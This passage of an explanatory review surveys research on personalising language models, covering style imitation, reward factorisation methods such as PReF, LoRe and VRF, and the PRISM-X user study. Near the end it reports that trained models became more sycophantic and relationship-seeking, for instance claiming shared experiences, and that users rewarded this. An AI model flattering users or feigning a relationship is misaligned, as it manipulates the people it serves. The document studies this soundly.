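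*Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when models wrote titles for researchers' papers. Fine-tuning on each author scored 0.461 on ROUGE-1, against 0.372 for putting five examples in the prompt. The paper's own method scored 0.440 without training. It estimates how fine-tuning would change the probability of each next word and applies that change directly. It can come close to fine-tuning with less than 7 per cent of the computation.

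Emails are a better test of style than ten-word titles, which leave little room for it. In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on nine people's emails, training them to produce each email from an instruction that a language model had written for it. The fine-tuned models clearly beat a model without fine-tuning that had similar past emails in its prompt. Six people also trained models on their own emails and rated the results from 1 (not useful) to 3 (very useful). The best training method, which extends LoRA, averaged 2.65, compared with 2.10 for prompting with past emails alone.

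Nicolicioiu and colleagues then asked people who knew the writers to pick out emails that seemed to come from a bot. They suspected 24 per cent of the genuine emails, 28 per cent of those from models trained on most of the writer's mail, and 64 per cent of those from an untrained model, which this time had no past emails to work from. There were only 25 emails of each kind, so 24 and 28 per cent differ by a single email. Still, this is better evidence of personal style than InMyStyle's scores, because the judges knew how the writers sound. The results also point to a risk of impersonation, because models trained on just 75 emails did nearly as well, with 32 per cent suspected, and a thief could steal that many.

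### Choosing among drafts without an adapter

*PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's past texts without training anything for that person. It starts with 41 style labels, such as "formal", "concise", "vivid" and "humor", and ten of the user's past texts. At each word of a past text, the method calculates the language model's probability for each label as the next word, with only the labels as candidates. Averaging these probabilities over the text gives a style description of 41 numbers that add up to one. The ten descriptions form a table, the user's preference matrix, and their average is the target.

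For a new request, the model writes ten drafts, and PrefReward describes each in the same way. It keeps the draft with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target. With only two labels, suppose the user's average is 0.7 concise and 0.3 vivid, one draft scores 0.6 and 0.4, and another 0.3 and 0.7. The divergences are

- 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.02
- 0.3 ln(0.3/0.7) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.34

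so PrefReward picks the first draft. Unlike an adapter, the target is something a user could read and correct.

The gains on product reviews were small. With Llama 2, an old model with seven billion parameters, PrefReward raised ROUGE-1 from 0.3139, the score with no information about the user, to 0.3161. With a smaller model that had already trained on the task, PrefReward scored 0.3387, compared with 0.3277 for the best method that retrieved past reviews. PrefReward also got to choose each review from ten drafts. Wu and colleagues don't report choosing among the same drafts with another user's target, which would show whether the style description matters. The method also can't produce a style that is missing from all ten drafts.

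### How well models imitate ordinary writers

Famous authors are easier to imitate than ordinary people, who have rarely written books, because a model has probably already been trained on the authors' work and there is plenty of text for further training. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on the books of 30 living authors, which took 583 times as many tokens as putting examples in the prompt.

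Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested imitation of 400 everyday writers. A model received a neutral summary of something the person had written, with or without five examples of that person's other writing, and wrote its own version. A program trained on the authors' texts then judged whether the imitation and the real text had the same author. These are the percentages that passed for GPT-4o:

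| Type of writing | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 57% | 64% |
| Blogs | 8% | 19% |

The news result is less impressive than it looks, because 93 per cent of the imitations passed even when the model had never seen the journalist's writing. The program was probably responding to the subject or to the shared conventions of news. Imitations of blogs, which leave more room for a personal voice, usually failed. Raising the number of examples from two to ten made little difference.

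Newer models have not solved this. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three Amazon reviews by each writer and asked for a review of a different type of product. They counted an imitation as successful if it was as close to the writer's reviews as two texts by one person usually are. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in 1.5 per cent of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro in 32.5 per cent, though Gemini did so largely by copying. The researchers had also made the task easier by choosing the 100 most consistent writers from 2,144.

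*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) suggests that prompting has so little effect because the model keeps most of its own style. Sawant tested four ways of prompting a model to write like each of 50 bloggers, including a control with no information about the blogger, and measured similarity with LUAR, a program trained on Reddit posts to recognise authors. Posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 on average, and posts by different bloggers scored 0.626. The imitations scored only 0.484 to 0.508 against the blogger they were meant to match, which is lower than the average for two different bloggers. Imitations of the same blogger did resemble each other more than imitations of different bloggers, so the model was changing its style somewhat for each one.

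Some of that gap may come from the format, since the bloggers wrote freely and the model wrote two or three paragraphs from a summary. LUAR, which Gupta and Ishihara also used, had never trained on AI text either. A language model was no better as a judge. It listed five style traits for each blogger and found 54 per cent of them in imitations written from a profile of the blogger, but only 43 per cent in the blogger's own posts. A language model had produced both the profile and the list of traits by summarising the same blogger, so an imitation could score well by following the profile.

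Nearly all this evidence concerns prompting. The email experiments suggest that training can work better than prompting, but they involved few people and a type of writing that is comparatively easy to imitate.

### What can go wrong

A model can seem to have learned someone's style when it has copied their topics or sentences. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews contained about 700 exact copies of sentences under each of two prompts, even though one strongly warned against copying, compared with only 58 in the writers' own reviews. In one case, the model took "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" and replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". When Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models past emails to consult, the new emails were in the right style but less accurate, apparently because they reused too much of the old ones. Including past emails during training helped, because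 the models learned to ignore irrelevant ones. InMyStyle has some protection against copying because the two halves of each pair cover the same content.

An adapter can also preserve a style that the writer has outgrown. InMyStyle gave a paragraph from 2012 the same weight as one from 2025, so its target was an average of thirteen years of writing, including contributions from co-authors and reviewers. Training on co-authors' writing can make an adapter's output worse. In 17 of the 18 cases where Salemi and Zamani found that an adapter made paper titles worse, the user was not the main author of most of the papers it had trained on.

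A system that looks up past documents can use a new one immediately, whereas an adapter has to be retrained. Retraining takes ten minutes to an hour, which is manageable for one person. Finding recent text that the person wrote alone is harder. If the training set includes documents that began as AI drafts, the adapter will learn the AI's habits as the user's own. The user may not notice, since participants in Baumler and colleagues' study found AI drafts they had edited just as representative of themselves as text they wrote alone.

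Rewriting can change what a text says. In one of Chakravorty's demonstrations, the smallest model left out the last two sentences of a passage, and in another it dropped the part about ways of brewing coffee. Its average BERTScore, used to measure preserved meaning, was still 0.94 across the three demonstrations, as high as any larger model's, so BERTScore does not reliably catch missing content.

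The method may also teach the adapter to invent facts. If a helper model leaves out a date while rewriting a paragraph, the adapter is trained to reproduce the date from the user's original even though it was not in the input. The step that deliberately drops words has the same effect on a smaller scale. Similarly, unsupported edits to clinical notes taught models to make unsupported statements. Removing pairs in which the original contains information missing from the machine version would probably help, but it would leave less training data.

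Salemi and Zamani found that adapters tended to help more as users had more documents, while looking up past documents helped less. For email, though, 25 messages were enough to reach about 90 per cent of the word-overlap score that models achieved with all of a person's training emails. Consistency also matters, and was the best predictor of success in Gupta and Ishihara's study, even among writers chosen for being consistent. Someone who writes rarely, and differently to each reader, gives an adapter very little to learn from. Conversations can sometimes make up for a lack of documents, as they did for a model fine-tuned on one man's conversations.

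## Estimating a new user's preferences from a few answers

A new user may have no documents or past edits for an assistant to learn from, but can still say which of two responses is better. Training a separate reward model on one person's choices takes far too many comparisons. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 from a single user to reach full performance that way. Their method, PReF, needs 10 to 20 because it first learns from other people what users tend to disagree about, and then only has to estimate the new user's preferences on those points. Three research groups proposed versions of this approach, called reward factorisation, in 2025.

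### Shared features and personal weights

Reward factorisation splits the reward into a shared part and a personal part. The shared part is a function φ(x, y), which takes a request x and a response y and returns a short list of numbers, the features. The personal part, λ (lambda), is a list of weights, one for each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the user's reward:

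r(x, y) = λ · φ(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Suppose there are only two features, detail and warmth, and the analyst who wanted every figure in the summary has weights of 2 and 0.5. Response A scores one point higher than B on detail and one point lower on warmth, so its reward for the analyst is higher by 2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a probability of sigmoid(1.5), or 0.82, that the analyst picks A. The model can use the same two features for a user with weights of 0.5 and 2, for whom the difference in reward is −1.5 and the probability of picking A is 0.18.

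The developer collects choices from many raters, records who made each one, and trains a neural network to produce features while fitting a set of weights for each rater. The network learns whatever features best explain the raters' choices, so the developer doesn't have to specify features such as detail or warmth.

This joint training is unstable because the choices determine only the product of weights and features. Doubling every feature and halving every weight gives the same rewards, and so does mixing the features together and adjusting the weights to match. PReF therefore starts from a table of choices, with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses. It gets its initial weights and features by applying singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large table as the product of two small ones. It also penalises large weights. Without these two steps,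 results varied much more from one training run to the next.

Because features can mix, a learned feature may not match a named trait. However, GPT-4 gave several of PReF's directions recognisable labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal".

PReF's table works only if many people judge the same pairs, and few datasets meet that condition. Participants in PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models, had no prompts in common, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to use a language model to play the participants and supply the missing judgments.

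### Why a few answers can be enough

When a new user arrives, the developer freezes φ and fits only λ. For each question s, let z_s = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) be the difference between the two responses' features, which the system can compute, and let a_s be 1 if the user picks A and 0 if the user picks B. The best weights maximise

Σ [ a_s ln sigmoid(λ · z_s) + (1 − a_s) ln(1 − sigmoid(λ · z_s)) ] − (β/2) |λ|²

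The sum is the log-probability of the user's answers. It has the same formula as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a few numbers. The differences z_s are the inputs, the answers are the outcomes, and the weights λ are the coefficients. The expression has a single peak, so a simple search will find the best weights, which was not guaranteed when φ and λ were trained together.

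The last term penalizes large weights, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters most when the user has given only a few answers. After one answer, a fit without it would increase the weights forever, because larger weights always make that answer more probable under the model.

PReF uses six or eight features, depending on the dataset, so a new user's answers only have to determine six or eight numbers. The network that computes the features has about half a billion parameters, but training on other people's choices has already fixed them. With 40 answers per user, going beyond six features improved results only slightly.

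### Choosing the next question

Some questions reveal much less than others. Suppose that in every pair the analyst sees, one response is more detailed but less warm, with a difference of (1, −1), and the analyst picks the more detailed one 82 per cent of the time. These answers show only that λ₁ − λ₂ is about 1.5. The weights could be (2, 0.5), (5, 3.5) or (1, −0.5), the last of which would mean the analyst dislikes warmth. A pair in which A is both more detailed and warmer, with a difference of (1, 1), would help to distinguish them, because the predicted chances of choosing A would be 92, almost 100 and 62 per cent respectively.

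PReF finds such pairs by keeping a record of what it has already asked:

H = Σ p_s (1 − p_s) z_s z_sᵀ + βI

Here p_s is the predicted probability of choosing A in question s, and I is the identity matrix. Each question increases H in the direction of its own z_s. For a new pair with difference z, the uncertainty is proportional to

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

which is large when earlier questions have said little about that direction. If the analyst has answered one question with difference (1, −1), and β is 0.1, the uncertainty is about 2.2 for another pair of the same kind and 4.5 for a pair that differs by (1, 1). PReF would ask about the second pair. It looks for the direction with the greatest uncertainty and generates two responses that lie as far as possible towards its opposite ends.

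In tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. This matters because few people would make 40 comparisons before using an assistant.

### Results of the three methods

PReF is the only one of the three whose developers tested it on people judging responses written for them. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 choices that PReF learned from, then 15 more between GPT-4o's usual answer and a tailored one. They chose the tailored answer 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 57 to 77 per cent).

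The weights may explain only part of the tailored answers' advantage. Every tailored answer was a revision of GPT-4o's usual answer, so the volunteers may have preferred it partly because it had been revised. A fairer comparison would have included revisions chosen for a different user.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger assumption about the weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to one. The analyst's weights of 2 and 0.5 become 0.8 and 0.2, which keeps their ratio but shrinks the reward gap in the example from 1.5 to 0.6 and the predicted probability from 82 to 65 per cent. Larger feature values can make up for this, but only by the same factor for everyone, so LoRe cannot represent one user feeling more strongly than another with the same priorities. It also cannot represent a dislike of warmth unless one of its features rewards coldness.

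The reward-feature models of Barreto and colleagues allow any weights, as PReF does. Their main tests used simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its proportion of adverbs. The model had to discover features of its own from 60 raters' choices. For 500 new users, it then predicted this share of choices correctly:

| Answers from the new user | Correct predictions |
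|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 90 | 79% |

A pooled model scored 63 per cent with no answers from the user. A user who stopped after five answers would therefore have been better off with the pooled model, and an assistant using this method should probably wait for about ten answers before relying on the personal weights.

| Method | Weights | Answers from each new user | New users in the test | Result |
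|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Any numbers | 15, selected by PReF | 28 volunteers | Won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's usual answers |
| LoRe | Shares that add up to one | About 4 | 643 PRISM participants | 71% of choices predicted, against 61% for a pooled model |
| Reward-feature model | Any numbers | 30, at random | 500 simulated users | 77% of choices predicted, against 63% for a pooled model |

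Barreto and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary pooled model already contains useful features. They froze all but the last layer of one, and refitted that layer to ten answers from each new user. Accuracy rose only from 62.6 to 62.9 per cent. They conclude that features learned without knowing who chose what cannot capture how people differ. That is plausible, but the last layer had 1,024 weights, and ten answers are very few for fitting that many, whatever the features are.

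### Allowing for uncertainty about the user

PReF, LoRe and reward-feature models all reduce a user to one set of weights, which looks equally definite after three answers or thirty. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, keep a distribution over the user's possible preferences instead. Their method, VRF, works as follows:

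1. A network turns each of the user's answers into a normal distribution over positions in a "preference space". The mean is a guess at where the user stands, and the variance shows how unsure the guess is.
2. VRF multiplies these distributions together, which gives more influence to the answers it is surer about.
3. It measures the distance from the result to each of several shared preference styles, which are also distributions. The closer a style is, the larger its weight. As in LoRe, the weights add up to one.
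4. When styles with substantial weight disagree about a pair of responses, VRF moves its prediction towards 50 per cent.

The last step divides the average reward gap by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the weighted variance of the styles' gaps. Suppose a user has weights of 0.8 on a detailed style and 0.2 on a warm one. The detailed style favours response A by 4 points and the warm style favours B by 4. The average gap is 2.4. Without this step, that would predict a 92 per cent chance that the user chooses A. But v is 10.24, so the division reduces the gap to 1.07 and the predicted chance to 74 per cent.

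On PRISM, VRF's predicted probabilities typically differed from actual frequencies by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a pooled model. Lee and colleagues do not report the same figure for LoRe or PReF, so it is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the distribution and how much from personalisation in general. VRF computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while the methods that fit weights by repeated adjustment take 83 to 114 milliseconds.

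One weakness of VRF is that it can assign the same uncertainty to a user whose answers contradict each other as to one whose answers agree. It combines answers by multiplying normal distributions, and the variance of the result depends only on their variances, not on whether their means agree. Two answers with a variance of 1 give a combined variance of 0.5 whether their means are 2 and 2 or 2 and −2. Contradictory answers therefore don't increase the estimated uncertainty unless the network already gave the individual answers a high variance.

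Lee and colleagues also ran LoRe again, and its advantage mostly disappeared. The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly for new users:

| Dataset | Pooled (Bose) | LoRe (Bose) | Pooled (Lee) | LoRe (Lee) | VRF (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied simulated users | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 choices per training user | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
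| PRISM | 61.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

The two groups started from different models. Bose and colleagues added LoRe to an existing reward model and left that model unchanged, while Lee and colleagues retrained a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues were also promoting their own method. Still, a developer cannot count on a ten-point gain on PRISM that becomes a small loss with another starting model. PReF did worse still on the simulated users, with 81.1 per cent for new users and 94.4 per cent for users in its training data.

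VRF's own lead over the pooled model is large for simulated users but only 1.4 points on PRISM.

### Users unlike anyone in the training data

Barreto and colleagues say their method can adapt to a person "even if their preferences are not reflected in the training data". This is true in an important sense. Imagine two raters, one with weights of (1, 1), who wants detail and warmth, and one with weights of (1, −1), who wants detail and no warmth. Neither is like a new user with weights of (0, 1), who cares only about warmth. But half of the first rater's reward minus half of the second's is exactly the new user's reward:

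0.5 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, −1) = (0, 1)

So features that explain both raters can also describe the new user, but only if subtraction is allowed. If LoRe's two features were these raters' tastes, its shares could produce only weights whose first number is 1, and every user would appear to want detail. Barreto and colleagues note a similar limit in an older method, PAL, which places each user between typical users and cannot represent anyone outside that range.

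The claim holds if the new user's reward is a weighted sum of features that the model could learn from the training data. To learn those features separately, the model needs data from raters who weigh them differently. If every rater valued detail four times as much as warmth, a single feature mixing the two in that proportion would explain all their choices, and nothing in the data would lead the model to separate them. The model then couldn't represent the preferences of someone who wanted only warmth.

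The user's preference must also be linear in the features. A feature for length doesn't work well for a user who wants medium-length answers, because any positive weight favours the longest answer and any negative weight the shortest. The network could learn a separate feature for medium length, but only if enough raters' choices showed a need for it. The same applies to a user who wants warmth in personal conversations and none at work.

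Adding raters helps more than collecting more answers from the same raters. According to the theory of Barreto and colleagues, even unlimited choices from a fixed group leave an error that only new people can remove. For a fixed number of choices, their bound on the error is lowest when each choice comes from a different randomly chosen person. But random recruitment is a slow way to find people with rare needs. If one person in a thousand has a particular need, a random group of 60 raters has about a 6 per cent chance of including anyone who has it.

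The simulations support the claim only in part. In the main test by Barreto and colleagues, most of the 500 new users had a combination of tastes that none of the 60 raters shared, and the model performed well. It also outperformed a pooled model when the raters and new users came from populations with different tastes. However, every combination came from the same list of 13 properties. PReF's simulated users each had two traits from a list of seven, and the PersonalLLM users are weighted averages of ten reward models, with weights that add up to one, as LoRe assumes. None of these tests could include a new user with a taste from outside its fixed set.

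Barreto and colleagues came closer to such a test by using existing reward models as the users. They trained on all but one, then adapted to the one left out. Their method usually matched or beat the pooled model. But each reward model had learned an average of many people's preferences, so none was likely to be very unusual.

### A need that no feature captures

Suppose the auditor who uses a screen reader likes detail, with a weight of 2, but cannot use tables, which amounts to a weight of −6 on any response that contains one. No rater used a screen reader, so the model has a feature for detail but none for tables.

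Detailed summaries often put their figures in a table. If the detailed summary in every pair has a table and the short one does not, the auditor's true reward gap is 2 (for detail) − 6 (for the table) = −4, and the auditor chooses the detailed summary only 2 per cent of the time. The model can attribute this only to detail, so logistic regression gives detail a weight of about −4. If the assistant then offers two summaries without tables, the model predicts a 2 per cent chance that the auditor will pick the detailed one, when the real chance is 88 per cent. More answers about pairs in which only the detailed summary has a table will make the estimate of −4 more precise without bringing it closer to the true weight of 2.

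If the table is in the short response as often as in the detailed one, the auditor's choices look random. The auditor picks the detailed response 51 per cent of the time, which gives detail a weight of about 0.04, as if the auditor hardly cared about it. In fact, the auditor was basing nearly every choice on which response had the table.

Choosing informative questions does not solve this, because PReF measures uncertainty only about the weights of the features it has. That uncertainty shrinks as answers accumulate, and H does not show when a feature is missing. VRF's variance also falls with every answer.

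PReF's human test could not have revealed the auditor's need. PReF derived its features from simulated preferences about length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence, and the researchers limited every response to a single paragraph, so no volunteer saw a table. Some volunteers chose the tailored answers almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the features may have missed what the indifferent group cared about. Those volunteers might also have been happy with GPT-4o's usual answers, and the results fit both explanations.

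A developer who knows about the problem can fix it by adding handmade features to the learned ones, which Barreto and colleagues say should be easy. For example, a program can check whether a response contains a table. The assistant could then learn most of what it needs to know from a single comparison between the same summary with and without a table. But somebody has to think of the feature first, and each extra feature adds a weight to estimate.

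The assistant should discard every response that fails an access need before using the weights to choose among the rest. Otherwise, even correct weights can select a response the user can't use. With weights of 2 for detail and −6 for tables, a response with a table outscores one without a table if it is more than three points more detailed, although the auditor can't read the figures in the table. If every candidate contains a table, the assistant has to write new ones.

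The auditor could also say "I use a screen reader, so no tables". For ordinary tastes, comparisons may work better than instructions. When a language model judged on behalf of PRISM participants, responses that followed the participants' own written instructions beat generic ones 62 per cent of the time, while PReF's responses beat them 77 per cent of the time after five answers. But in a written instruction, users can name something that the developers never thought of, which they cannot do by choosing between two responses.

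### A fixed catalogue of personas

Another way to avoid training a model for each user is to prepare a few styles in advance and pick one. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (October 2026), Shen, Xia and colleagues train four personas, each as an adapter on a shared model: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. A small classifier selects one persona, or combines two such as warm and concise, based on signs in the request of what the user wants. The user does not have to answer any questions first.

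Three people blindly compared this system with the same base model given written persona descriptions in its prompt. The system won 56 per cent of the time, counting ties as half a win, but there were only 96 comparisons. When a language model judged a larger set, the figure was 62 per cent.

Shen and colleagues based the personas on preferences that PRISM participants had described in their own words, grouping the participants by the style they emphasised most. Among the training users, 326 wanted an impersonal assistant, 254 a warm one, 127 a concise one and 75 a thorough one. Another group wanted the assistant to ask clarifying questions, but it was too small to train a persona on. No mixture of the four personas meets this preference, because none of them was trained to ask the user anything.

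The researchers also left out 198 people who wanted sources or verification, because a model without tools could not satisfy them in a single response. Leaving them out is reasonable for an experiment, but a product with this catalogue would have nothing suited to them. Minority preferences could also be lost from a group's summary, which kept only requirements that at least 20 per cent of the group's training users had expressed.

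The test could not show how well the method serves users whose preferences fall outside the four personas, because every simulated user wanted something the catalogue contained. A language model had rewritten each test request to hint at one of the personas or one of four combinations of them. Shen and colleagues warn that personalisation can reduce people's preferences to coarse categories.

Reward factorisation is more flexible, because it can place a user anywhere along its features instead of in one of eight combinations. But it doesn't necessarily treat small groups better. Fitting the preferences of a group that makes 1 per cent of the training choices improves the overall fit only slightly, so a model with six or eight features will probably use them for differences that divide more people. The catalogue is easier to check, because someone can read it and notice that clarifying questions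 are missing. With learned features, a developer would have to recruit people who want clarifying questions and check whether the model predicts their choices.

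## Testing tailored models on the people they were tailored to

Most tests of reward factorisation used simulated users, and the human test of PReF had only 28 volunteers from two universities. PRISM-X, an experiment published in May 2026, was much larger. Kirk and colleagues trained models on preferences people gave in 2023, then had 530 of those people try the models without knowing which was which.

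### The preferences from 2023

To collect the preferences in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to complete a survey and then hold six conversations with language models. The survey asked for details such as age, gender and education, and asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. Two conversations could be about anything, two had to be about the participant's values, and two had to be about something controversial in their community.

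Participants saw replies to their opening message from up to four of the study's 21 models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The model they rated highest then gave two replies to each later message. The researchers told all the models to stay within 50 words so that people would not choose a reply just because it was longer.

On average, a participant sent 18 messages and rated 46 replies. The two replies to each later message came from the same model and were more alike, so those ratings probably reveal less about a person's tastes.

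The data gave some reason to expect personalisation to help. Among participants in the United States, the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a person's favourite when it appeared with three others picked at random.

### The experiment in 2025

In September 2025, 530 participants from 52 countries came back for a session of about 52 minutes. Each of them talked to four models:

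- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a freely available model from Meta with eight billion parameters.
- The pooled model was the same model after further, pooled training on all the PRISM participants' preferences.
- The personal model had the same further training, plus a learned representation of each participant.
- The prompted model was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave each person one of four versions, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters and either a short or a long description. The short one listed details such as age and employment. The long one added the participant's own statement from 2023 and a summary of their past choices written by GPT-4o.

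Participants typed an opening message and saw replies from all four models side by side. They picked the reply they liked most and the one that felt most personalised. Then they kept talking to all four for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and said how much they would pay for each. They did this once for each type of conversation from 2023 and once for emotional wellbeing, a subject outside the training data. The labels on the models changed each time so that nobody could carry over a judgement from an earlier conversation.

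### Ten numbers for each person

A written profile adds words to the input, and the model converts them into vectors. The personal model instead adds ten vectors, which together are called the user's embedding. These vectors don't correspond to any words, and training adjusts their values directly.

In a model of this size, each vector contains 4,096 numbers, so an embedding has 40,960, far too many to learn from 18 messages. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, who devised the method, solve this by mixing each embedding from a shared bank:

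e = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₀V₁₀

Each V is a set of ten vectors. Everyone shares the same ten sets, and only the weights w₁ to w₁₀ differ from person to person. This resembles reward factorisation, except that an embedding changes what the model writes, while reward factorisation scores existing responses.

### How the personal model learns from choices

Training adjusts the bank, the weights and an adapter that all users share. The method, P-DPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Kirk and colleagues used for the pooled model. DPO needs no separate reward model. Because the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), a trained model implies a reward for each response:

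r(y) = β ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + constant

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing response y, and π(y) is the trained model's. If training has made a response more likely, its implied reward is higher. The constant is the same for every response to one request, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

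P-DPO uses each choice twice: once with the embedding of the person who made it, u, and once with a generic embedding, u₀. If the person chose A over B, training tries to reduce

−α ln sigmoid( r(A, u) − r(B, u) ) − (1 − α) ln sigmoid( r(A, u₀) − r(B, u₀) )

The weight α sets the balance between the two parts. Kirk and colleagues set both α and β to 0.5.

Suppose the manager who wants three-line summaries chooses a short response, A, over a long one, B. With the manager's embedding, training so far has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The difference in reward is 0.5 ln 2 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = ln 2, or 0.69, which predicts a 67 per cent chance of choosing A. With the generic embedding, neither probability has changed, so the prediction is 50 per cent. The negative natural logarithms of these two predictions are 0.41 and 0.69, and training aims to reduce their weighted sum, 0.5 ×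 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.55.

Training could lower this by making the generic model favour short responses too. But if most people choose long responses, their choices train the generic model to favour those, and the manager's own weights have to capture the manager's taste for short ones. The model can also use the generic embedding for newcomers, who have no weights yet.

Li and colleagues tested whether the method can learn a minority taste. They took ten raters of Reddit summaries and altered the data so that seven always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven. For the other three it produced empty summaries, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as a success because an empty summary is logically the best output for someone who always picks the shorter one. But the result is also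 clearly miscalibrated, since nobody who asks for a summary wants an empty one.

### Which models people preferred

The table shows first choices after the opening replies, and the ratings and weekly prices that people gave after the full conversations. The last two columns compare each model with the generic one.

| Model | First choice | Rating out of 100 | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
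| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Further training on PRISM clearly helped, even though the preferences were almost two years old. The advantage extended to conversations about emotional wellbeing. The prices are weaker evidence than the ratings because nobody had to pay.

Most of the improvement came from pooled training. The personal model's average rating was only 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's, and people ranked it above the pooled model 51 per cent of the time.

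Even the 1.46-point gap depends on how the analysis treats technical errors. About 6.7 per cent of conversations contained an error message in place of a reply, and the pooled model had more of these than the others. Kirk and colleagues adjust for the errors statistically. When they instead exclude the trials that contained an error, the gap is 0.7 points, and when they exclude every participant who ever saw one, it is 0.4. The personal model's small lead in first choices is about the same in all three analyses.

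The gap may be small because even a pooled model can adapt to the kind of question someone asks, and Kirk and colleagues point out that returning participants may have raised the same subjects as before. Having people rate the personal model when it uses a stranger's embedding would also help. If they liked it just as much, the ten personal weights would not be improving their ratings.

An earlier test had suggested a larger benefit. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play PRISM participants and compare a personal model with one trained by ordinary DPO. The personal model used ten shared sets of vectors and no written information about the user, as in PRISM-X. It won 65 per cent of comparisons on messages from 70 participants, and 51 per cent on a smaller sample of 76 messages.

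People were also poor at recognising which models had information about them. In 79 per cent of trials, the reply they liked best was also the one they judged most personalised. They picked the pooled model as most personalised more often than the generic one, although neither had information about them. They picked the prompted model less often than the generic one, although its prompt described them. Asking users whether an assistant feels personalised therefore seems to measure mainly whether they like it.

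### Longer replies and flattery

All four models had instructions to answer in about 50 words, but their opening replies differed in length, averaging 355 characters for the personal and pooled models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that someone would choose a reply by 1.57.

Length explains nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage in first choices. Its odds of being chosen were 0.80 times the generic model's, and 0.98 times after adjusting for length. In the ratings, the same adjustment reduced its disadvantage from 3.6 points to 2.0, so length explains a little under half.

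There is still no sign that the descriptions helped. The long description did no better than the short one, and people rated the 70-billion-parameter Llama model six points lower than the smaller one, possibly because it kept more closely to the word limit. Kirk and colleagues did not optimise their prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the most capable models. Their result is therefore weak evidence about profiles in today's commercial assistants, which are far more capable than either Llama model.

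Adjusting for length also reduces the personal model's lead over the generic one from 5.8 points to 3.3. Kirk and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that individual personalisation offers something besides longer text. But the pooled model, which has no information about the individual, still leads the generic one by 2.5 points. The personal model is then about 0.7 points ahead of the pooled one, and the two have equal odds of ranking first. The adjustment may be too strict, though, because learning to write longer answers was an improvement if people wanted fuller ones than 50 words allow.

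Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several features. Specificity means giving concrete, relevant detail instead of platitudes. Relationship-seeking means behaving like a friend, for example by claiming to have had the same experiences as the user. The table shows how much higher each feature was in the personal and pooled models than in the other two, and how many rating points were associated with each one-unit increase in that feature.

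| Feature | Rise | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The products are only a rough guide to what people were rewarding, because the figures are correlations. By this estimate, specificity mattered most, but sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for almost a third of the total. Pooled training alone increased both, so they are not a side effect of knowing the user, although an assistant's memory can make sycophancy worse. The experiment's conversations lasted only a few minutes, so it can't show whether people would still like these traits after months of use.

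### What people said about personalisation

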